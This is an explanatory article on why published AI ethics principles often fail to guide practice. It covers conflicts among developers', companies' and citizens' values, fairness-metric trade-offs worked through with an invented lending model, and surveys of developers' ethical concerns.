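# Putting AI ethics principles into practice when developers, companies and citizens hold different values

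## What are AI ethics principles, and whose values can conflict?

An AI ethics principle is a general moral requirement for AI systems or the people who make them, such as fairness, transparency, privacy or the avoidance of harm. Governments, companies, universities and professional societies have published hundreds of documents that list such principles, most of them since 2016. These organizations want to influence what engineers build, but researchers who study this mostly report that the lists have had little effect. The difference between what published principles require and what development teams do is usually called the principles-to-practice gap.

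The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted one of the best-known lists of AI ethics principles. One of the five principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is that AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". The Recommendation has no legal force, but it is a political commitment by the governments that sign up to it. It also calls on all "AI actors", meaning every organisation or person with an active role in a system's life from planning to retirement.

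Company lists are shorter and plainer. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* gives six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Under transparency, the company writes that the creators of AI systems "should be open about the usage and limitations of AI".

Professional codes are older and apply to individuals. The Association for Computing Machinery (2018), in its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, tells computing professionals to "avoid harm", which it defines as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". It puts the public good above every other consideration and warns that the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". A Microsoft engineer who belongs to the association is therefore expected to follow both the company's principles and the association's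 code.

These lists mix values, principles and requirements. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared 40 guidelines and noticed that issuers list equality, responsibility and auditability side by side. Equality is a value, responsibility is a principle, and auditability is a requirement that a system and its makers should meet. Requirements concern how to achieve the goals that values and principles set. Most writers, including Rudschies and colleagues, call all three kinds "principles".

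### From a few codes to hundreds of guidelines

Engineers argued about their responsibilities long before there was an AI industry. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener announced in 1947 that he would no longer publish work that "irresponsible militarists" might misuse, and that in 1970 American mechanical engineers set a goal of becoming a profession sensitive to its duties to the public. The Association for Computing Machinery had a code of ethics by 1992.

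Ethical guidelines specifically for AI came later. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for these guidelines and found 84 sets, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had issued its own. Google and SAP published their principles in 2018. The OECD followed in May 2019, and a month later the G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text.

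Jobin and her co-authors sorted the contents of the 84 documents under eleven headings, none of which applied to every document. Transparency came up in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in six.

These counts show agreement on words more than on substance, though people often cite them as proof of a global consensus. The heading "justice and fairness" covered non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility and the right to challenge a decision, so two documents could count as agreeing when one dealt with biased data and the other with appeals. The transparency heading was just as broad. Some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, others the uses of data or the limitations of the system. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, whereas companies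 mostly suggested technical solutions. Other reviewers looked for a common core of principles and reached different results. Rudschies and colleagues compared four such reviews and found that justice and fairness was the only principle all four treated as central.

By 2020 attention had moved from writing principles to applying them. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, describe this as a move from the "what" of AI ethics to the "how", and note that more than 80 published guides had not prevented a run of news stories in 2020 about questionable AI in healthcare, education, policing and recruitment. The "how" is called operationalisation, which means turning a principle into requirements, measurements, thresholds and procedures that a team can follow and check. Microsoft was early to do this. It set up an ethics committee in 2017, adopted its principles in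 2018 and then created an Office of Responsible AI, and it now has a company-wide standard for applying the principles. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes how other AI developers have built programmes with risk management, evaluation benchmarks and incident reports. Some of the early wording has also passed into law and official guidance. For example, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations, among others, use the OECD's definition of an AI system.

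Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, call the collection of toolkits, guidelines and frameworks "expansive and robust", but add that the problem persists.

### Developers, companies and citizens

The people who must apply a principle, the people who pay them and the people who live with the result may want different things. A developer here is anyone who designs, builds, trains or tests an AI system, including researchers. Company goals are what an employer rewards and pursues in practice, such as revenue, growth, launch dates and contracts, as well as its stated mission. Citizens' values are what members of the public want from AI and its makers, whether or not they use the product. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) contrasts AI with medicine and argues that nothing guarantees a common aim among these parties, and that companies and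 their employees owe their main duties to shareholders.

Developers and companies can come into conflict over ordinary work. Suppose an engineer finds that a tool for ranking job applicants gives older people lower scores and asks for three weeks to find out why, but the manager has promised the customer delivery on Friday. The engineer's professional duties can also conflict. Under its professional code, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) expects members to keep trade secrets and follow their employer's rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. It also expects them to report signs of risk, and accepts that they may need to "blow the whistle" if leaders do nothing.

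A company's values can conflict with citizens' values even when no developer objects. For example, a company funded by advertising tunes its video feed to keep people watching, but many of those people, or their parents, would prefer a feed that made it easier to stop.

The conflict between developers and citizens gets less attention, perhaps because stories about technology and conscience tend to portray engineers as the public's advocates. Suppose a programmer with strong views on privacy builds a health assistant that keeps no record of past conversations. A patient with a long illness might gladly give up some privacy to avoid explaining the same history every week. The programmer, though sincere, would be imposing their own ranking of values on people who never agreed to it.

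Published guidelines offer some evidence that their priorities vary with who wrote them. Rudschies and colleagues assembled 14 guidelines from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private companies. Ten of the public documents and nine of the expert ones listed freedom as a principle, but none of the company ones did. However, five of the companies endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom, so the difference is a little smaller than it looks. Ten public bodies included respect for democracy and the rule of law, but only one company did. That company, the game-software maker Unity Technologies, promised only not to "knowingly" interfere with democratic systems. All the documents were in English and dated from 2016 to 2019. A government's guideline is also weak evidence of what citizens want.

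Values can also conflict within each of the three groups. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing research on the gap between principles and practice, describes a company as a collection of groups with different incentives. A sales team and a safety team, for example, may want opposite things from a launch. Among citizens, a person refused a loan by a bank's software may have different interests from a saver whose money the bank would have lent. In such cases, the ACM's code gives more weight to the needs of the less advantaged, but many citizens would dispute that rule.

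People who share a moral purpose can still disagree about values. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, build or govern AI tools against human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone has ethical motives. Investigators tend to prioritize detection and evidence, while people who support survivors tend to prioritize safety and care. These priorities can also conflict in the software. Some of the features that developers treat as signs of trafficking in escort advertisements also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so a tool that flags more possible victims may also put more sex workers under surveillance.

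### What companies state and what they reward

A company's published values can also differ from the values it uses to decide promotions. The two need not conflict. Microsoft's page about responsible AI presents its principles beside an invitation to "accelerate business growth with trustworthy AI", which isn't dishonest, because trust helps to sell software. Problems start when following a principle takes money or time and staff can see whether the company puts the principle or the business first.

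The gap between ethics codes and practice is older than AI. Ruster cites a 1990s study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of ethics programmes at America's thousand largest firms. Cheap measures such as written codes were very common, but firms varied so much in the effort they put into applying them that many codes were largely symbolic. Organisation scholars use the term "decoupling" when stated policy, daily practice and results do not match.

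Ethics washing is a narrower and more serious charge than decoupling. It means using ethical statements to improve a reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. The suspicion was already common when Jobin and colleagues did their count in 2019. Mittelstadt found it hard to dismiss, because the lists of principles contained few specific recommendations but gave policymakers a reason not to pursue new rules. Some writers, including Ruster, treat decoupling and ethics washing as much the same thing. That seems a mistake, because ethics washing implies a motive, whereas a firm can decouple by adopting a principle in good faith and then failing to fund it.

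Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, proposes a separate term, "ethics suppression", for one such case. The company has real review structures, but they lose influence over decisions as competition shortens deadlines and shifts authority elsewhere. Frimpong illustrates the idea with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, relying on governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. These sources can show that the distinction makes sense, but not how often either practice occurs, because outsiders rarely see reviewers being overruled. The distinction suggests asking whether a company's ethics review has ever delayed or changed a product, which is a better question than whether the company is sincere.

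### Not knowing and not being able

One reason a principle can have no effect is that a team does not know what it requires. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, observe that an engineer may be convinced that fairness matters and still not know how to design a fair system. Their training course for engineers and reviewers includes a fictional conversation in which a person asks a chatbot for privacy and then reveals that they are panicking. Privacy, safety and transparency support different answers about whether the chatbot should alert a parent, a teacher or a doctor, and whether it should tell the person if it does. Goodwill and a generous budget would not settle these questions.

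In the second failure, someone knows well enough what to do but lacks the power or incentive to do it. Ruster cites interviews by Widder and colleagues with software engineers who could identify a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist. Many of them did not act because they feared for their income, future employment or visa. Executives can also be held back from acting if they believe a rival will launch first.

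Researchers mostly attribute the gap between principles and practice to people either not knowing what to do or not being able to do it. In *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, Sadek and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and grouped the reasons into five. Three are problems of not knowing: guidelines are abstract, values are hard to choose and reconcile, and success is hard to measure. The fourth, a lack of internal advocacy and accountability, is a problem of not being able. The fifth, the fragmentation of AI development across many teams, is both, since an engineer who handles one component may neither see the harm nor control the part that causes it.

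Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 AI practitioners and interviewed six more. Of the survey respondents, 91% said that designing AI products ethically was very important, but fewer than two-thirds felt confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think the issues through. Interviewees also complained that there were too many frameworks and that the principles gave them little clarity. The researchers recruited survey respondents through social media and mailing lists, which probably attracted people who already cared about ethics, so the 91% is likely too high for the industry as a whole.

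These failures need different remedies. Training and better measurements help an engineer who does not know what fairness requires in a hiring tool. They do little for one who has already found the bias but cannot move the launch date. That engineer needs authority, protection or an outside regulator. The failures also make each other worse. A vague principle is hard for an employee to invoke because nobody can prove that the company has broken it, and a company with no incentive to follow a principle has little reason to make it precise.

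Do-Ngoc and Carmel object to describing the problem as a gap. They argue that this assumes a principle has a settled meaning before development begins, whereas people work out what it means as they deal with particular data and users. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot establish that for AI in general, but the objection does show that "not knowing" is ambiguous. Sometimes an answer exists and the engineer has yet to learn it, such as how to measure a trafficking detector's false alarm rate. In other cases, people may disagree about the answer. A police officer, a charity worker and a sex worker may each have a different considered view of how many false alarms are acceptable for each victim found, and the developer has to choose one threshold.

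## Why does a principle not tell an engineer what to build?

Choosing the threshold for a trafficking detector is a late step in a longer process. The team first has to decide what the principle means for its product, write that meaning down as a requirement, and choose a metric, a number that stands in for the requirement. It then sets a threshold and designs a test to check whether the metric reaches it. Every step includes a judgement about what matters, and people who accept the same principle can judge differently. Prégent and Grinbaum cite a 2026 survey whose respondents had particular trouble turning ethics requirements into design measures.

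### From principle to test

Suppose a bank promises that its AI systems will be fair, and an engineer has to apply the promise to a model that decides who gets a loan. The engineer first needs to know what "fair" means. It could mean that two people with the same finances get the same answer, that the model is equally accurate for every group of applicants, or that every group gets a similar share of the loans.

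People who care about the same principle can interpret it in opposite ways. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found this with privacy in their interviews about anti-trafficking tools. One interviewee's organisation runs a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation. Its designers assumed an abuser might be watching the screen, so the chatbot has no user accounts, records no internet addresses and resets after two hours without activity. An investigator who gathers intelligence from the dark web took privacy to mean lawfully handling the data they held, and was ready to use personal data "as I see fit" in cases of exploitation.

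An interpretation becomes a requirement once the team says whom it covers and what it forbids. The engineer at the bank might write that the model must not disadvantage any group. That leaves open whether to compare groups by sex, age, ethnicity, postcode or some combination, and whether a higher interest rate counts as a disadvantage. If the team omits a group, the later steps won't protect it, however carefully the engineer carries them out.

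Some principles have too many metrics to choose from, and others have too few. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics principles from 257 computing papers. Fairness had 367 measures, while seven principles, including dignity and solidarity, had 79 combined. A team that wants to show measurable progress therefore has a reason to work on fairness first.

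There is even less guidance on thresholds. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set the limit. Rismani and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the right limit depends on the use and on how much risk people will accept. Exact equality between groups is rarely feasible, so practitioners use rules of thumb, and in adopting one they decide how much inequality to tolerate. Under the 80% rule, for example, the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group.

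Testing a system also involves choices. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot directly observe how many good applicants it turned away. Someone has to decide whether to estimate that number or to lend to some doubtful applicants to find out. Even a good test result may be weak evidence that the system is harmless. Among all 791 measures, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to a harm that users later experienced.

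OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is a rare public account of the whole process. The company starts from the principle that its chatbot, ChatGPT, should be objective, and describes months of work to turn this into "a measurable signal". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI defined five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, favouring one side of an ambiguous topic, and refusing political questions without justification. A second model then scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased). The definitions are sensible, but someone still had to decide which topics are ambiguous and which refusals are justified. The Decoder also reported that less than 0.01% of answers in real use were biased, a figure that depends partly on those decisions.

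### One lending model and two kinds of fairness

In an invented example, 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply to the bank for loans. In Group A 60 would repay a loan, and in Group B 30 would. The bank's model approves 60 people in Group A, of whom 48 repay, and 30 in Group B, of whom 24 repay.

The model performs equally well for both groups on two common measures. Its precision (the share of approved people who repay) and its true positive rate (the share of creditworthy people it approves) are both 80% in each group. But its false positive rate (the share of would-be defaulters it approves) is 30% in Group A (12 of 40) and 8.6% in Group B (6 of 70).

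Better engineering of the same model could not remove this difference while keeping the other two measures equal, because an identity links all of them:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here FPR is the false positive rate, TPR is the true positive rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that would repay. The identity follows from counting approvals. The model correctly approves a fraction TPR × p of the group. For every correct approval it makes (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or one wrong for every four correct when precision is 80%. Dividing the wrong approvals by the share of would-be defaulters, 1−p, gives the false positive rate, which is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30 for Group A and about 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086 for Group B. If PPV and TPR are equal across the groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ, unless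 the model makes no wrong approvals or no correct ones. To bring Group A's rate down to 8.6% at the same precision, the bank would have to approve about 17 people in that group instead of 60.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both were right. In the county ProPublica studied, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, so a tool with equal precision was bound to have unequal error rates.

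A false positive also means something different in each setting. In a court, a defendant can lose their freedom because of it. In a bank, it is a loan that goes bad, and it isn't obvious which group the unequal rates harm, since weaker applicants in Group B get fewer chances to borrow, while those in Group A end up with more debts they can't repay.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. First, among people in either group who get a score of 70%, about 70% should turn out to have the predicted property. Second, people who have the property should get the same average score in both groups. Third, people who lack it should also get the same average score in both groups. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly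 or the property is equally common in both groups. This is true whether a person or software assigns the scores.

However, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners seldom need exact equality. When they allowed gaps of up to five percentage points between groups, many possible models came close to equalising precision and both error rates, provided that the groups' base rates differed by less than about 20 points. In a set of Taiwanese loan records, where men and women defaulted at rates 3.3 points apart, they found a solution however many customers the lender selected. But they already knew the outcomes when they searched, so a model that has to predict the outcomes might not find the same solution. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets that also suggest the impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-off.

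This is a good reason to examine the data before giving up on any of the measures. It helps the invented bank less, because that bank's groups differ by 30 points. To bring all three measures within five points of each other, the bank would need a more accurate model or would have to make far fewer loans.

The bank earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 15 on each default, so the model's 72 repaid loans and 18 defaults produce a profit of 450. A colleague objects that Group B gets only half as many loans as Group A and proposes approving 45 people in each group. Then 38 people in Group A and 27 in Group B would repay, and the profit would fall to 275.

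| | Equal precision: Group A | Equal precision: Group B | Equal approvals: Group A | Equal approvals: Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Repay | 48 | 24 | 38 | 27 |
| Default | 12 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 84% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 8.6% | 17.5% | 25.7% |
| Profit | 300 | 150 | 275 | 0 |

Most of the lost profit comes from the 15 extra loans to Group B. Only three of the borrowers repay, and the other 12 are left with debts they can't pay. The bank also rejects ten creditworthy people in Group A whom it would otherwise have approved.

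Even so, the equal-approval policy has a serious defence. Group B may have a lower base rate because its members earn less or because banks refused them credit in the past, and a lender that follows the base rate helps keep it low. The equal-approval policy also satisfies the 80% rule, while the equal-precision policy fails it by approving Group B at only half Group A's rate.

The principle "be fair" doesn't determine which policy the bank should choose. A supporter of equal precision can argue that approval means the same thing in each group and that creditworthy people have the same chance of approval in both. A supporter of equal approvals can argue that both groups get the same access to credit. The principle also puts no monetary value on equal access, so the bank can't use it to decide whether equal access is worth 175 in lost profit, or whether shareholders or other borrowers should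 bear the cost.

### When principles pull against each other

The bank's dispute is mostly about a single principle, and adding more principles adds more conflicts. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, argue that people interpret principles differently, that most are too general to guide action, and that principles conflict in practice. Their example is a recommendation from a committee of Britain's House of Lords that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Taken literally, this would forbid a diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors but can't fully explain its decisions, even if every patient wanted to use it.

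Whittlestone and colleagues want the field to study such tensions directly. They pick out four as central:

- using personal data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy
- accurate prediction, against fair and equal treatment
- personalisation, against solidarity and citizenship
- convenient automation, against self-fulfilment and dignity

They also separate strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, from conflicts that exist only because of current technology or institutions. Research might remove a conflict caused by current technology, but a company launching a product now still has to make the trade-off. The bank faces both kinds. The identity makes its trade-off strict when base rates are unequal and predictions are imperfect, but better data about applicants could reduce the number of errors the bank has to distribute.

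Canca (2020), in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, thinks that many apparent conflicts between principles come from badly sorted lists. Canca counts three principles as core because they protect things that are valuable in themselves: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Others, such as transparency, privacy and accountability, are instrumental, meaning they matter because they serve the core ones. A team may replace one instrumental principle with another that serves the core principles better. Judges and defendants need an explanation from a system that informs bail decisions so that they can question the result and notice bias. When a system optimises a car's energy use, thorough safety testing protects drivers better, so they don't need an explanation.

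This advice is useful because it would keep many teams from treating every item on a list as equally binding, although many people would deny that privacy is only a means. Canca accepts that it doesn't settle conflicts between core principles. In one of the article's examples, scientists want to train a system to diagnose a dangerous contagious disease. Asking patients for proper consent to use their data would delay the work and lead to more infections, but skipping consent would violate their autonomy. The sorting also doesn't help the bank much, because both lending policies appeal to the same core principle, justice.

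Canca recommends bringing in ethicists for hard cases, since they can apply complete moral theories. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) likewise urges software engineers to look beyond lists of principles to traditions such as utilitarianism and duty-based ethics. A theory would make the bank's reasons explicit, but the bank would still have to choose which theory to use. A utilitarian would consider the effects of each loan, while someone who starts from duties might insist on equal treatment whatever the effects.

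If expert analysis leaves several acceptable options, Canca says, an organisation's principles should state its priorities, such as whether it puts individual autonomy above reducing harm. Few organisations seem to have done this. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, found no detailed ranking of values anywhere in the AI ethics literature. Petersen also objects to reducing all values to one, such as well-being, because decision-makers would still disagree about what well-being is and what promotes it. Petersen thinks some conflicts have no morally best answer. Clearer definitions can resolve superficial conflicts. For instance, transparency may not require a company to show its algorithm to everyone. Petersen would leave the remaining conflicts to democratic deliberation that hears the people affected. This is reasonable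 for a sentencing algorithm, but parliaments will not debate every threshold in every product.

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, explain why professional and company codes leave so much open. They imagine plotting possible designs by how well each serves privacy and transparency. A team can discard any design that another beats on both values. The designs that remain are efficient, meaning that the team can gain on one value only by losing on the other. A code can require the team to choose an efficient design, but which one to choose depends on how the software will be used. People may accept close location tracking of professional athletes to catch doping, but would be appalled if a navigation app did the same to its users.

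Gogoll and colleagues expect several bad habits to follow. Developers can pick whichever value in the code justifies the cheapest option, stop taking the code seriously, check for ethical problems only after the product exists, or trust their gut feelings. These predictions come from an argument rather than observations, although the paper cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which telling participants to consider the ACM's code had no observed effect on their decisions.

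They also point out that a developer controls only part of the outcome. For a robot that cares for old people, society decides whether such robots are acceptable, managers decide whether to build one, and a project team decides what it should do. The developers are left with questions such as whether the robot needs to store its video. By the same logic, the bank's engineer should not decide whether equal access is worth 175. But engineers sometimes make such decisions anyway. Gogoll and colleagues mention that when people asked Google to remove personal information from search results, an engineer effectively decided some of the requests by flagging them as a bug, without a final review by the legal team.

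### Trade-offs at an Australian research agency

Developers describe similar conflicts in their own work. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at the CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Each participant received a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI principles and chose the three or four most relevant to their projects.

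One participant called the trade-off between privacy and usefulness "the real challenge that we are always dealing with". Removing personal details from data, or adding random noise to hide individuals, can make a model less accurate. Accuracy also conflicted with explainability, and one participant's team had sometimes chosen a slightly weaker model because they could explain its predictions. Another participant thought explanations were needed only until people knew how often a system failed. Privacy could also hinder accountability when finding the cause of a failure required information a partner wanted to keep secret. In medicine, developers sometimes restricted their data to one ethnic group so that the system would work reliably, which disadvantaged everyone outside that group.

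The participants also disagreed about what fairness meant. Some took it to mean training on diverse data, others removing identifying information, and one said that the people who bear the burdens of a system should also get the benefits. One participant said a loan system "has to be the same no matter what is the population", which leaves open what has to be the same. In the invented bank, it could be precision or the approval rate, and the two lead to different policies.

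The study took place at one public research body in early 2021, and its participants were volunteers or colleagues suggested by other participants, so it can't show how common these conflicts are across the industry. But the conflict between privacy and accuracy comes from the techniques themselves, so it probably appears wherever people use them. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that weighing such risks and benefits "should not fall to the designers and developers of AI systems alone".

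### Is vagueness useful?

Defenders of broad principles can reply that vagueness is useful. Whittlestone and colleagues, despite their criticisms, say that principles help people from different fields commit to shared values and can later form a basis for standards and regulation. Petersen adds that guidelines draw attention to values that deserve critical thought. Vagueness also leaves room for local judgement. Any rule precise enough to set the error rates of a lending model would be wrong for a cancer test, so it may be better to state the aim and let people who know the case work out the details.

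The agreement is real but limited. A bank that refused everyone in Group B regardless of their finances would violate almost any interpretation of fairness, and a shared principle helps people to say so. But few engineers need help with that case. When engineers have to choose between the two policies in the table, supporters of each policy can believe that everyone who signed the principle agrees with them. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that principles can make a debate look settled when people have only postponed it.

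The argument from local judgement depends on the assumption that decisions differ because the cases differ. The anti-trafficking interviews are a rough test of this assumption. The chatbot and the dark-web investigation serve different purposes, so opposite approaches to personal data may be right for each. Local judgement seems to have worked well in another project, where frontline staff wanted a screening tool to store workers' photographs to distinguish people with similar names. The developers refused because they thought the risk to the workers was too great.

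But two people who worked with law enforcement also disagreed. The dark-web investigator thought that protecting data "at all costs" got in the way of the cause. The other, who had an academic background, thought a system became far riskier once it identified individuals, and accepted weaker investigations to protect human rights. A third interviewee, who worked on data-driven investigations, had almost nothing to say when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that professional background affects which concerns people notice at all. So few people described their own reasoning that this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that local judgement always reflects local facts.

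A vague principle therefore seems acceptable as long as somebody makes it specific when applying it. The bank could state in a page which groups it compares, that it equalises precision and the true positive rate, that it accepts a 30-point gap in approvals as a result, and why it decided against giving up 175 in profit to close the gap. A rejected applicant from Group B could then dispute a particular decision and the reason for it.

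## What do developers value, and what do they do when a task troubles them?

Developers are often the ones who have to make a vague principle specific, so it matters what they value and what they do when their work conflicts with those values. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking developers. Several of the best studies cover software developers in general, including many who don't work on AI. The broader scope probably matters little, because an engineer who builds a workplace tracker answers to the same managers whether or not it uses machine learning.

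### From a bug to the whole business

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) chose not to define "ethics". They asked software engineers whether they had "ever had ethical concerns" about a system they had to work on, what they did about it and how it ended. They advertised the survey on Twitter, on programming forums, on the blog of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and at a developer meetup. In the summer of 2022 they received 115 responses, 68 of them from North America, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. These people had been writing code for 17 years on average.

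Seventeen respondents worried about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Environmental damage came up four times, and lost jobs and inequality three times each. Five of the respondents with military concerns had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones. One respondent's company collected customers' locations although its product didn't use them, and another respondent had to tell shoppers that an item was "almost out" of stock when it wasn't. A principle such as transparency helps little with the most common worry, because a military drone can be transparent, accurate and well tested and still kill civilians.

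The counts cannot show how common each concern is in the industry, because people without one had little reason to answer. A more useful measure is how much of the employer's business each concern called into question, which Widder and colleagues divide into four scopes: a bug, a deliberate feature, an entire product, and the organisation's reason for existing.

One engineer interviewed about their work had raised concerns on two jobs. On the first, the engineer noticed a problem in crane simulations when construction crane accidents were in the news, and the company eagerly investigated and found a data entry error. On the other, the engineer had to write a feature that rounded down property coordinates when assessing properties for insurance, which would have wrongly denied some people cover. The engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood, suggested adding a third answer for properties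 on the boundary so that someone would check them. The client said she didn't care, and the manager threatened to fire the engineer. Both problems had a technical solution, but the people in charge wanted one only in the first case.

Better code can't resolve the two larger kinds of concern. A consultant had to build a model that would find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt, so that a lender could sell them high-interest loans. A more accurate model would have done more harm. Another interviewee, an engineer who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender, objected to the company but not to the task. The engineer never raised the concern, because doing so would have meant "asking to shut down the business".

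### How common are these conflicts?

Two later surveys give a rough idea, because their participants were not recruited specifically for having a concern. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area, including Silicon Valley, by smartphone in mid-2024. These developers were mostly men, with a median age of about 30, and 60% worked for firms with more than 1,000 employees.

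| What respondents said | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers face ethical issues in their work | Miklian and Hoelscher | about 80% |
| My employer's software raises ethical issues | Olson and colleagues | 57% |
| I have regretted the social impact of a project at my current company | Miklian and Hoelscher | over half |
| My employer has asked me to work on software I considered unethical | Olson and colleagues | 38% |
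| Under pressure, I would build something that restricts people's freedoms | Miklian and Hoelscher | 74% |

The highest figure for ethical problems, 80%, is for a statement about developers in general, so someone who had never had a problem at work could agree with it. The 38% comes closest to measuring conflict between a developer and an employer, but the other 62% of those who answered said this had never happened to them. The 38% also depends on the respondent's standards, since a developer with few scruples will rarely consider a request unethical.

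Miklian and Hoelscher also asked respondents whether an employer had ever pressed them to build a feature in a way that might restrict human rights. They write that many had felt such pressure but give no figure. They report that 81% thought the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced the company's products "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

The 74% in the table are respondents who said they would comply with pressure to restrict certain freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that someone could use to spy on citizens. The other 26% would refuse or take the matter to someone more senior. Miklian and Hoelscher take this as a sign that most developers comply with problematic orders despite strong personal ethics. But many useful security features could also serve surveillance, so some respondents may have thought this one worth building. One of the possible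 answers was to do it "without significant objection", which suggests that others would object first and then comply. The 74% therefore doesn't measure how many developers would act against their conscience. Refusing in a survey has no consequences, so the share who would refuse or escalate a real order of this kind is probably lower than 26%.

Answers also varied with the size of the employer. Among respondents at small start-ups, 38% thought their product was currently doing society more harm than good, compared with 11% at large firms. This may be because start-ups try riskier ideas, but Miklian and Hoelscher also suggest that staff at large firms are more careful about what they admit.

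### Leaving it to the law

Developers often start with the law when they explain how they decide what is acceptable. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) reports on three online workshops held in summer 2021 with 19 people who worked with AI, many of them in cybersecurity or media. Most participants' first concern was that a system should work reliably and comply with the law. A few said this was the right thing to do or served the public, but most talked about successful projects and avoiding fines.

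Beyond that they disagreed. Most thought companies had some duty to protect vulnerable users, but one firmly rejected the idea, saying such a duty was too vague and would stop companies from doing their work. One participant wanted people to decide for themselves what data to give a company, while another thought the public would rather have someone else take care of it. The workshops were small and the organisers recruited participants through personal contacts, so the results can't show which of these views is typical. They do show that developers don't share a single set of values that could be compared with those of companies or citizens.

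Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, had already found a similar reliance on the law in interviews with 21 practitioners in Australia. According to Ryan and colleagues' summary, the practitioners first checked whether an action was legal, and many put ethics second or called it "nice to have". They knew their employers had ethics codes and were certain that their organisations behaved ethically, but they couldn't say what was in the codes. They expected lawmakers and employers to decide what was ethical.

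Orr and Davis describe these practitioners as mediators. Powerful bodies set the terms of their work, users use the product as they choose, and the AI system may change after they build it. The practitioners accepted some responsibility for the results but assigned much of it to others.

A good argument for this attitude is that parliaments have a democratic mandate and engineers do not. But no law sets most of the thresholds in most products, and managers often understand the system less well than the people who build it. A developer who leaves a decision to lawmakers who have never considered it will usually end up making it anyway. One of the Australian interviewees admitted that practitioners often make trade-offs "naively and in line with our own experiences".

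The way companies build AI makes it easier for developers to see ethics as somebody else's job. Widder and Nafus, in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, whose systems typically combined software modules that many different people had worked on. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power, competence or responsibility. Someone who trains a general image classifier may not know that a customer will use it at a border crossing, and the customer's engineers may be unable to examine how it works.

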